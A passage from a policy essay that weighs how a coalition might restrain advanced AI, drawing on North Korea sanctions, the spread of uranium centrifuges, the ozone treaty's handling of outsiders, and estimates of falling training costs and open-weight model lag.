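Russia then showed that a patron can weaken detection as well as penalties. Since 2009 a UN panel of experts had investigated violations of the sanctions on North Korea and published its findings. In March 2024, while Russia was using North Korean ammunition in Ukraine, it vetoed the panel's renewal. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted for renewal and China abstained, but the veto closed the panel at the end of April. This threatened to lower p, the probability of detection, for every kind of violation, including those that did not involve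 Russia.

Eleven states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, responded in October 2024 by forming the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. It published its first report in May 2025, on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, and a second in October 2025, on North Korea's cyber operations and its IT workers abroad. No outsider can veto its work, but it lacks the UN's authority, and none of its members can inspect what crosses North Korea's borders with China and Russia. A restraint coalition could probably keep collecting evidence after a split of this kind, because intelligence services and satellites can operate without a UN mandate, but it might not be able to get the patrons to act on that evidence.

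Russia could end the panel by veto because the panel's mandate had to be renewed every year. The sanctions have no expiry date, so lifting them takes a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. The veto can therefore protect either a patron or a coalition, depending on whether a measure lapses or continues when members disagree.

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran designed it so that a veto could not stop UN sanctions from returning. Under the resolution that endorsed the agreement, the earlier sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in late September. Russia and China declared the move legally void and refused to recognize it. Although they could not block the decision, they could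 still ignore it, and they were among the states whose compliance mattered most to Iran.

### What a tenth patron adds

A single great-power patron can help its client in ways that many separate traders cannot. It can pay for the client's survival without making a profit. Secondary sanctions deter it less, and it can obstruct monitoring that would also expose other violators. If it produces the good that the coalition withholds, it can supply the client directly.

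After that, each additional patron should matter less, because there is less damage left to repair. In the version of the worked example with heavier penalties (L = 200), the outsider abstains as long as s is at most 0.625. Suppose each patron compensates for 40 percent of the remaining loss. These numbers are invented, and the records do not show how the effect of patrons changes with their number.

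| Patrons | Share of the loss compensated (s) | Added by the last patron | Outsider abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40 points | Yes |
| 2 | 64% | 24 points | No |
| 3 | 78% | 14 points | No |
| 10 | 99% | 0.4 points | No |

Here the second patron breaks restraint and the tenth adds almost nothing. With the original, lighter penalties, the first would have been enough.

Extra patrons also give the target backups, because the coalition has to turn all of them to cut off support. If it has an 80 percent chance of turning each patron, independently of the others, it has a 64 percent chance of turning both of two patrons, a 13 percent chance of turning all of nine and an 11 percent chance of turning all of ten. Again, the first few extra patrons reduce the coalition's chances the most. If one patron is a great power that the coalition cannot turn at all, the target hardly needs the others.

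A second great power can weaken the first one's influence over its client. North Korea's economy suffered terribly when Soviet support ended, and a client with only one patron has to listen to it. China could in principle use its position to restrain North Korea, but Russia has offered an alternative source of support since the invasion of Ukraine, which weakens China's threat to withdraw its own. This matters to a restraint coalition whose best hope is that a patron will restrain its client.

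Ten small patrons may matter more when there is no great power among them. Felbermayr and colleagues point out that many modest increases in trade can add up to a large one. Competition between suppliers also lowers the price the client pays for help. However, the number of friendly governments is a poor guide to whether the client can get a specific input such as advanced chips. Ten patrons that cannot make the chips can only pass on what they get from others, and the coalition can try to cut off that supply. A single patron able to make the chips would weaken the sanctions more than those ten combined.

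## Two case histories: uranium centrifuges and the ozone treaty

An outsider doesn't need a patron if it can make the withheld good itself. The gas centrifuge shows how outsiders can gain that ability even when a technology is closely held. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outward, leaving slightly more of the lighter uranium-235 near the center. Thousands of centrifuges working in stages can make fuel for a power reactor or, with more enrichment, material for a bomb.

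By contrast, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, eventually included every country. Its members penalized countries that stayed out, and all of them had joined about two decades later.

### How centrifuges came within reach

Soviet engineers and captured German and Austrian scientists perfected the basic uranium centrifuge in 1953. One of the captives, Gernot Zippe, later rebuilt it for the US Atomic Energy Commission, and the US government published his reports between 1958 and 1960. The National Security Archive describes how the secretary of state and the commission's chairman then tried to persuade Western European allies to keep further work secret. Their effort came too late, and nine countries had successful programs within a decade.

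Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. The article concludes that the basic machine is within reach of nearly all states, without foreign help or export-controlled materials. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, gives more detail in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense*, published the same year. Seventeen of the twenty countries started with small, simple machines, and fourteen developed them to a level suitable for making weapons without foreign assistance. (A summary of the article by Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, puts the number at thirteen.)

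The American and British programs of 1960 each had at most 15 technical staff, with ordinary metalworking equipment and no useful experience. Each had a design ready for mass production in about 15 months. Australia's program never had more than six people and took almost six years, the slowest on record. Programs with known dates took 25 months on average.

Making the machines in quantity is a larger but easier job. About 5,000 of them can produce 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for one implosion bomb, the more efficient type. Kemp estimates that 15 to 30 workers could build that many in a year on an assembly line turning out 20 a day. Britain hired unskilled workers to make parts for its first pilot plant. At the price a German firm quoted for an early version, 5,000 machines would cost less than $10 million in 2012 dollars, though the building, pipes and control systems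 would probably cost more than that. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's estimate of $20 million for a whole plant, small enough to fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator.

Export controls cover few of the things such a plant needs. They apply to finished rotor tubes, but a state can buy the unformed metal and shape it. They also apply to the electrical drives that spin the rotors, but the British ran their first centrifuges with hi-fi amplifiers.

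The phrase "nearly all states" goes somewhat beyond this evidence, because more than half of the twenty countries were industrial economies and one of the twenty, Libya, never got its program to work. "Without foreign assistance" also needs qualifying, since almost all the programs that began after 1960 used the reports the US government had released. Like a developer working from published AI research, these programs had no supplier that could cut them off, but they did not have to discover everything for themselves.

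American policy also gave other countries a reason to want centrifuges. To make plutonium harder to get, the United States promoted reactors poorly suited to producing weapons plutonium. These reactors run on enriched uranium, which at first came from the major nuclear powers. In 1973 the United States feared that demand would exceed its capacity and briefly stopped taking orders, so its customers saw more reason to become self-sufficient. A coalition that withholds a useful good may similarly encourage outsiders to make their own.

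### Why small plants stay hidden

A nuclear reactor gives off a lot of heat and traces that instruments can detect at a distance, but according to Kemp's chapter, a centrifuge plant has no comparable signature. Montgomery is less pessimistic in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, attributing the probable discovery of North Korea's covert enrichment site at Kangson to heat. But *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016) reports that nobody had yet deployed a robust system for finding covert programs through environmental traces, partly because simple countermeasures can defeat the sensors.

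The historical record supports Kemp's argument. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, but the United States didn't learn of the Soviet centrifuge plants until Russia disclosed them about 34 years later. American intelligence missed Iraq's centrifuge program even though it suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb. Libya's program went undetected for about 16 years, while Iran's was discovered within six years.

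These delays are long compared with the time a small program needs. By Kemp's figures, an average program would take 25 months to develop a machine, another year to build 5,000 of them and another year to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. The total is about four years if the steps run in sequence and nothing goes wrong. A coalition that took six years to find the plant could therefore find it two years after the program had enough uranium for a bomb.

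Investigators found many of the programs they uncovered through the programs' purchases from others. American intelligence was already watching A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist, and most of what it knew about Libya concerned the country's dealings with his black-market network. It knew little or nothing about Libya's work at home. Some export rules let a government block the sale of any item that might help a weapons program, but only if it already suspects the buyer.

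Finding a site also doesn't guarantee that a coalition can stop the program. Syria gave up after Israel bombed its reactor in 2007, apparently because North Korea had supplied the technology and Syria could not rebuild it alone. Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor seems to have strengthened Iraq's ambitions and pushed it toward centrifuges. According to Russia Matters, the nuclear expert Matthew Bunn concludes that the current war with Iran has set back the country's nuclear program but increased its desire for a weapon. In the inequality for when an outsider abstains, force can raise both C, the cost of independent development, and G, the gain from having the technology.

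### When outsiders become suppliers

*Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004) describes another way countries bypassed the established suppliers. Developing countries with different technical strengths traded weapons technology among themselves, each filling gaps in the others' programs. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials, so some details are uncertain.

The central trade was between Pakistan and North Korea. Pakistan wanted a missile that could reach deep into India, and North Korea had one with a range of at least 1,000 kilometers. North Korea had agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium program and wanted another route to a bomb. North Korea provided the missile plans, and Khan's laboratory reportedly provided centrifuge designs and components. By 2001 North Korea was trying to buy parts for about 4,000 centrifuges, enough to enrich uranium for one or two bombs a year.

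Khan's network also sold Iran two containers of surplus equipment for $3 million in 1994 and 1995. It earned an estimated $100 million from Libya, which was only a customer in this account and was to get a nearly complete enrichment plant with components made in Malaysia. North Korea reportedly sent Libya 1.7 tons of uranium gas for the centrifuges. Israeli sources claimed that Iran helped North Korea with enrichment in return for missile engines.

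North Korea's missile industry is the clearest example of a buyer becoming a supplier. In the late 1970s, North Korea bought a few Soviet-made Scud missiles from Egypt and worked out how to copy them. It later sold missiles to at least seven countries, including Egypt. The sales broke no agreement, because neither North Korea nor its customers belonged to the group of states that restricts missile exports.

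Braun and Chyba argue that such trade saves time and money. Pakistan launched its program in 1972 and seems to have begun producing highly enriched uranium only in 1985 or 1986, whereas North Korea appeared likely to need about half as long. They warn that fully developed, such rings would eventually make export controls irrelevant. A ring can be dangerous even if no member could build the whole weapon alone, so the number of friendly outsiders matters more when each has something the others lack.

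Montgomery argues that the Khan network slowed proliferation. Khan stole incomplete plans for a centrifuge that its European developer had already abandoned. Pakistan took six years to build a version of it, while other countries developed simpler machines by themselves in about two. Iran and Libya inherited the same problems. Because the customers used the same parts, intelligence agencies learned what to look for. By 2003 they had penetrated the network so thoroughly that they could follow a shipment from the factory and intercept it on its way to Libya.

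This is a strong argument against assuming that every transfer helps the recipient. But it compares Iran and Libya with countries that ran competent programs of their own, and Libya might have achieved just as little with a simpler design. North Korea is a partial exception, because it chose a better Pakistani model and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Montgomery accepts that this increased its stockpile, though its first test, in 2006, used plutonium. Future outsiders can also learn from Khan's customers to avoid the black market and work alone.

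### Why so few countries built the bomb

Few countries became nuclear powers despite the spread of centrifuges and the trading rings. Knox and Squassoni (2021) count nine nuclear-armed countries and 191 parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. All nine are among the twenty countries in Kemp's survey. Of the other eleven, South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and ten never built any. Among the countries that built bombs, only Pakistan made its first with uranium from centrifuges. The rest used plutonium or uranium enriched in other ways.

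In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), the political scientist Jacques Hymans mainly seeks to explain why so few of the countries that could build a bomb have done so. He objects to counting a state as nuclear merely because it has developed the capacity, since states can move away from a bomb as well as toward one. If access to the technology were enough, there should be many more nuclear powers by now.

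Montgomery agrees that access is not enough but puts less weight on motives. A country also needs skills that nobody can write down, a capable industrial base and competent management, and other states try to obstruct it at every stage. Lack of motive is one of several obstacles, and it seems to have kept Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, Australia and West Germany from going much beyond exploring the option.

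In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says that most capable states seem satisfied with being able to build a bomb if they need one. Many value their economic and security ties with countries that oppose proliferation, and some see forgoing the bomb as part of being a responsible state. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, adds that states in the treaty benefit from their neighbors' restraint and do not want an arms race. By Jenkins's count, only nine states are known or suspected to have pursued secret nuclear activities after joining, and seven of them stopped well short of a weapon.

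Nuclear weapons may also be worth less than they seem. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Why Nations Don't Want Nuclear Weapons* (2026) argues that North Korea could deter an attack before it had them, because it could threaten Seoul and had China's support. According to Russia Matters, Bunn argues that a few warheads deter little until a country can deliver them and protect them from a first strike. Developing those abilities takes more time and money, and an enemy may attack before the force is ready.

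These explanations are hard to separate because states with the least need for a bomb often had the most to lose by building one. Sweden's restraint does not show that a penalty would have stopped a more determined state. Taiwan and South Korea are better evidence for penalties. Political pressure ended their weapons programs because both depended for their security on a country that opposed proliferation. Pressure failed against Pakistan and Iran. The record suggests that low motivation and dependence on a coalition can each restrain a capable state, and that denying technology mainly delays a weapons program. Kemp still sees some use in export controls, which according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) help keep high-performance centrifuges from spreading and further hinder poorly organized programs.

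### Restraint when the technology makes money

States have been far more willing to forgo nuclear weapons than the centrifuges that could help make them. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, by Wood, Glaser and Kemp, describes the centrifuge as the workhorse of the international enrichment industry. A state that develops centrifuges can sell reactor fuel, and it gives up no income by never building a bomb.

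Reprocessing and enrichment plants show the same contrast. Reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent fuel, made little economic sense for civilian power. In the 1970s and 1980s a voluntary norm helped to limit their spread, although states refused to give up the right to build them. Enrichment has an obvious civilian use, so a similar norm would be harder to sustain. Kemp calculates that an idle full-size reactor costs its owner about $1.1 billion a year, which is about the price of a modern enrichment plant that could supply thirty such reactors. Even a plant that can't compete on the world market may therefore be worth having as insurance against a cutoff in fuel supply.

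International fuel banks would reduce the need for this insurance. But a country that trusts the market gains little from a fuel bank, and one that fears political interference with its supply may also distrust the bank. Kemp doubts that fuel banks would attract many of the states a coalition worries about.

A coalition that limits the capability of AI models asks firms and governments to give up something they could sell or use. They would be more like a country asked to forgo uranium enrichment than like Sweden when it decided against a bomb. The small number of nuclear powers is therefore a poor guide to how many actors outside the coalition would show restraint. It is a better guide for technologies with little commercial value, such as engineered pathogens, though a small group with none of a government's reasons for caution might decide to make one.

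### How the ozone treaty dealt with outsiders

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were also profitable. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronic parts. A country that kept making them while others stopped could have sold them to everyone else.

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol was meant to prevent this. From January 1990, members had to ban imports of CFCs and certain related chemicals from countries outside the treaty. The amended text also banned exports to those countries from January 1993. A ban on imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, car air conditioners and fire extinguishers, followed later in 1993. The treaty also provided for a possible ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics, but its members later decided this was impractical. Members agreed not to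 subsidize exports of equipment that would help outsiders produce the chemicals.

Members could exempt a country that had not joined the treaty from the trade bans if they determined that it complied with the limits and it supplied data to prove it. The treaty also had a minimum participation clause like the one in Barrett's model of trade sanctions. It could take effect only after at least eleven states had ratified it and those states accounted for two thirds of world consumption in 1986. Members already made up most of the market when the trade bans began.

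The penalties came with generous terms for poorer countries. Developing countries with low consumption had ten extra years to meet the limits, and in 1990 richer members agreed to pay the added costs of switching. They planned an initial fund of $160 million for three years and promised $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In September 2009 the protocol and its parent convention became the first two UN treaties that every UN member had ratified.

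China and India could already make CFCs, a technology dating from around 1930, so withholding equipment would not have stopped them. The trade bans threatened their access to foreign markets, while the fund reduced what they would lose by joining. Because the two inducements were introduced together, we can't tell from the record how much each contributed. The members hardly ever had to carry out the threat against a large economy, which could mean either that the threat worked or that it was unnecessary.

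### What cheap substitutes contributed

Other chemicals could replace CFCs in most uses. Makers of spray cans had begun switching to other propellants in the 1970s, and some electronics companies found they could clean parts with water or skip the cleaning. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop producing them. It was developing replacements and could expect to sell them once a ban applied to its competitors too.

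The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the treaty's original limits would cost the United States about $21 billion through 2075 and bring it more than $3 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths. On those figures, cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did. In Barrett's ten-country example, by contrast, each country would rather leave most of the effort to others.

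Substitutes reduce G in the inequality, because a violator gains only the difference in value between the forbidden technology and the best legal alternative. If the forbidden technology is worth 100 to an outsider and a permitted one is worth 90, breaking the rules gains the outsider only 10, so even a weak penalty with uncertain detection may deter it. The supervised computing clusters that MIRI proposes could reduce G for an outsider that wants better medicine or software, but not for one that wants to be the only one with the strongest model.

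The ozone treaty still had to be enforced. Smugglers brought large quantities of CFCs into the United States in the 1990s, when the ban on new production had raised prices there. Russia could not meet its 1996 deadline to stop making CFCs. The other members restricted its exports and helped pay to close its factories, which stopped production in 2000. In this case, a major state broke the limits openly and was willing to stop for a fairly small sum.

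### The return of CFC-11

The treaty's hardest known enforcement problem arose among its own members and involved CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, and a worldwide ban with narrow exceptions took effect in 2010. Old foam was still leaking CFC-11, but emissions should have declined as the foam aged.

In May 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tons a year, or 25 percent. Demolishing old buildings could have released some of the gas, but could not plausibly have released that much so quickly. Measurements in Hawaii suggested that the new emissions came from eastern Asia.

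A year later, Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the source in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. They used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where CFC-11 concentrations rise when the wind carries polluted air from the mainland. They then used weather models to work out where the gas had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tons a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise.

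Air samples can trace emissions to a province but not to a particular factory. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted making foam with CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government inspected foam makers, shut down illegal production and prosecuted some of those responsible.

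Emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018–2019*, by Montzka and colleagues (2021), found that emissions dropped by about 18,000 tons in a year, to 52,000 tons in 2019, close to the average for 2008–2012. A companion study by Park and colleagues attributed roughly 60 percent of the decline since 2014–2017 to eastern China.

The monitoring had serious gaps. Scientists noticed the problem about five years after it began and needed another year to locate the main source. They found it only because two suitable stations happened to be downwind. Much of South America, Africa, India and the Middle East had no station close enough to detect regional emissions, so nobody could say where the rest of the increase came from. Emissions also understate production, since most of the gas remains in new foam for years.

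The delay did limited damage because ozone depletion depends on emissions that build up over decades. The episode probably set back the ozone layer's recovery by a few years at most. An AI coalition might not have six years between a violation and irreversible harm.

Reliable public evidence and a government willing to act on it stopped the violators. They operated in a member state, and the trade bans played no part in stopping them. China had little reason to protect foam makers that were saving money on an ingredient, but it might have acted differently if the foam makers had been giving it a military advantage.

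### Comparing the two cases

| | Uranium centrifuges | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Small plants leave few traces and some stayed hidden for decades | The gas stays in the air for about 50 years, but locating a source requires nearby stations |
| Legal substitutes | Imported reactor fuel, which suppliers can cut off | Other chemicals and processes, often at little extra cost |
| Reward to a violator | Secure fuel supplies and the option of a bomb | Modest savings or profits |
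| Suppliers | Few at first, later many states and a black market | A limited number of chemical firms, later also producers in developing countries |
| Patrons | States traded technology and shielded clients for strategic reasons | No major state had a strong reason to shield violators for long |

The rewards and substitutes probably explain more of the difference between the two cases than detection does, since they also determined whether anyone wanted to be a patron. Detection did not keep the ozone treaty together in its early years. China and India joined long before scientists could trace emissions to a province, and their decision to join was public anyway. Centrifuge technology spread despite an intense intelligence effort.

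The number of suppliers mattered mainly because it affected how long a coalition could wait to act. In the late 1980s, most of the CFC industry was in countries that were ready to act, and the treaty brought in China and India before they could supply other outsiders with the CFCs that members stopped making. The United States began trying to keep centrifuges secret after the essential reports were public. If a coalition waits until outsiders can supply one another, it will have to persuade many more of them that the forbidden technology isn't worth having.

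Advanced AI has some features of each case. Large training sites are probably easier to find than a centrifuge plant in a building the size of a cafeteria, and the best chips come from fewer suppliers than CFCs did. But a government that wants an advantage over its rivals may not be satisfied with any permitted model, and a great power with that aim could be a determined backer of violators or a violator itself. A coalition could copy the ozone treaty's trade bans and payments, but violators might have more to gain than they did under that treaty.

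## Measurements of how fast independent AI development gets cheaper

Centrifuges came within reach of most states over several decades. Training an AI model to a given standard is getting cheaper much faster. Training a program to classify photographs with 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use this example to explain how falling costs affect large and small developers.

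### More developers and stronger leaders

Costs fall because chips perform more operations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer operations to reach the same performance. Pilz and colleagues describe two results. More actors can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and every actor, including the largest, gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

If efficiency triples every year and a leading developer spends 1,000 times as much as an outsider, the outsider can match the leader's present model after about 6.3 years. By then, the leader's current budget will buy a model that would cost 1,000 times as much today. The outsider therefore never catches up at these spending levels, and in practice the largest developers have also raised their spending faster than others.

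This protects a coalition against an outsider that wants to be ahead of its rivals, because a model that is six years out of date won't put it ahead. It offers much less protection when the danger depends on absolute capability. A model that can help design a pathogen is just as dangerous when somebody else has a better one, unless they can use the better one for defense. Pilz and colleagues think this could work in cybersecurity, where a stronger model might find flaws before attackers do, but they warn that biotechnology may greatly favor the attacker. Coalition members would also be limiting their own models, so they might not have much stronger ones for defense.

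### How fast the requirement falls

Much treaty design assumes that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. The figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho et al. of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.4.

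If the computation needed for a given task falls threefold a year, a task that takes 1,000 chips today would take about one chip after 6.3 years. A training run that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP after ten years. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its rated speed, so a single H100 would need 32 years for the run today and less than five hours after ten years.

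In the worked example at the start, restraint failed once C, the cost of independent development, dropped from 40 to below 28. If C were all compute, a threefold yearly fall would bring it to 28 in about four months. Salaries and data don't get cheaper at that rate, so the real decline would be slower. With the heavier penalties (L = 200), the outsider would abstain even if development cost nothing.

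Some newer estimates are close to the old one. The prices companies charge to run open-weight models have fallen about 3.2-fold a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in 2025 guessed about fourfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year.

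Other estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025. It tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach each level of capability, and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median across levels was a 16-fold drop per year, and an average weighted by the analyst's judgment was 60-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold per year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

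| Estimate | Yearly fall | Time for a thousandfold fall | What 10^24 FLOP would become after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho et al. | About 3 times | 6.3 years | 1.7 × 10^19 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 3 years | 10^14 |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 2.5 years | 9 × 10^11 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 1.7 years | 1.7 × 10^6 |

The last column shows that the higher rates can't continue for a decade. It includes 10^14 operations, which an H100 performs in a tenth of a second, and 1.7 million operations, which is far too few to train a language model. But two or three years at these rates would make it hard for a coalition to enforce restraint, even if the rates fell afterward.

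The evidence for any particular rate is weak. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so some trend lines rest on a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found yearly falls of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, but describes the method as quite unreliable. The older estimates are too low because, according to Epoch AI, they largely miss post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. But developers can also train models to do well on well-known tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

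### Whether small developers get the same gains

All these extrapolations assume that an improvement helps a small training run as much as a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed improvements from a small modern language model, one at a time and together, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy.

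Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. Together, the tested improvements made training 7.9 times more efficient than with an LSTM, the kind of network that language models used before 2017. Adding published estimates for untested improvements brought the total to about 76 times. Ho et al. had estimated a gain of 22,000 times over the same period.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes and found that much of the missing gain depends on scale. The Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient than the LSTM, the design it replaced, at a low level of performance and 29 times more efficient at a higher one. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023 training runs, an early Transformer would be 352 times more efficient. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data adds another factor of 3.7 at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes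 account for 88 percent of the total gain the researchers could reconstruct. For a training run of only 10^16 FLOP, all the algorithmic improvements of a decade might amount to a factor of 20, less than the gain from better chips.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses these results to estimate that efficiency would have risen 155-fold between 2017 and 2025, instead of 21,400-fold, if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. At that slower rate, about 1.9 times a year, a thousandfold gain would take 11 years instead of 6.3. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from one invention, the Transformer, and there may not be another like it.

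These findings would be good news for a coalition that limits training compute, but they are uncertain. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the paper extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The experiments also left out post-training and better training data. Epoch AI suspects that better data explains much of the recent progress, partly because models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

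*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises a different objection. New algorithms may have helped large training runs more than small ones because developers were scaling up and looked for methods that suited large runs. Under a lasting limit on compute, researchers might look for methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The slower historical rate would then be a poor guide to progress under a restraint coalition.

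The size of the hidden project also matters. A hundred H100s running for a month at 40 percent of their rated speed perform about 10^23 FLOP, more than the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP that Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023. A hidden cluster of that size would therefore already benefit from most of the gains they found. Scale-dependence protects better against somebody with one or two chips. It would also protect against larger projects if future improvements help only in runs bigger than today's.

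### How much compute the research needs

A coalition could try to slow the decline by limiting the compute available to researchers for experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 published innovations that Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper.

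The innovations often required very little compute. All the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and each model was trained on a single machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation, though some of those needed many chips for a short test. If researchers had been limited to eight H100s, or to the compute that trained OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, about half of the innovations would still have been possible. Barnett concludes that neither compute caps alone nor denying chips to a rival state is likely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

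However, among research innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might slow research noticeably.

The estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests of whether an idea works in large models, so researchers used more compute than the estimates show. But they had little reason to save compute and would probably manage with less if they had to. The study also covers only published innovations for the main stage of training. The largest developers may have found unpublished ones that needed far more compute.

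### Whether a research ban would slow the decline

Some treaty drafts go further and would ban research into more efficient training. Barnett's figures suggest that the ban would be hard to enforce, because a few people with eight chips can do useful work and leave little evidence. The ban would also have to define what counts as research. If much of the progress comes from better data, a team could make training cheaper by cleaning up a data set, which looks like ordinary software work.

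A ban could still slow outsiders considerably by stopping publication. The innovations in Barnett's catalog came from papers that anyone could read. If member states' laboratories stopped publishing, outsiders would have to make the next discoveries themselves, with less compute and fewer specialists. But they would keep access to everything already published, as the later centrifuge programs did.

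Forethought argues that a research ban is less necessary if most improvements depend on scale, because a cap on training runs would then slow progress by itself. Researchers under the cap may even overlook important ideas, since an improvement that would transform a large model can look modest in a small one. But if the coalition let training runs keep growing, the best improvements would become so obvious that a research ban could hardly keep people from finding them. A research ban therefore looks most useful as an addition to a cap, and a poor substitute for one.

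In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) doubts that scale matters this much for recent progress. Companies probably compare new algorithms with ones from a few months or a year earlier, and training runs don't grow much in that time. In an invented example, an apparent yearly gain of about 3x shrinks to 2.5x when compute stays fixed. If Davidson is right, a cap would slow progress less than Forethought's long-run comparison suggests, and the case for a research ban would be stronger.

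### How far open-weight models lag behind

An outsider that can download a capable model doesn't have to train one. The estimated wait for such a model depends on which test is used to measure capability.

| Source | What it compared | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General capability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
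| US government evaluators | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, April 2026 | 8 months |
| British government evaluators | Hacking skills, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's separate cyber index | Hacking skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The three-month gap in the first row is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model. Raschka found that the gap was 64 days when the model's parameters came out in November, while the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. These figures compare models that the public can use, and the leading developers may have had stronger ones in private for some time.

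Public tests probably make the lag look shorter than it is. The evaluation in the third row, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), included tests that developers could not have seen in advance. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro appeared to be only about two months behind. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 tests, with a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

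Even the longer estimates of the lag give a coalition less than a year. If a closed model turns out to have a dangerous capability, an open-weight model may have it six to nine months later, and nobody can recall the copies. The lag could also widen. A joint assessment by the British and American institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, was significantly behind the newest models at hacking.

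### Learning from a stronger model

Part of the catching up may come from distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI gives DistilBERT as an early example. It kept 97 percent of the capabilities of BERT, the model it was distilled from, and took 3 percent as much compute to train. Developers now use related methods to produce large amounts of artificial training data.

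That 3 percent leaves out the cost of training BERT. A distilled model is not fully independent, because somebody had to build the stronger model first. MIRI's figure of 16 to 60 times a year describes how quickly developers caught up with capabilities that others had already demonstrated, when they could buy access to the stronger models. The measured rates mean something different for a coalition that keeps everyone below some level of capability, because the first violator would have no stronger model to learn from.

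Later violators would find development much easier. If the first one released its model, or merely sold access to it, others could copy it or learn from its outputs, and the cost of development would drop for every outsider at once. This gives a coalition another reason to act before the first violator finishes and to supervise the most capable permitted models.

### What runs on ordinary hardware

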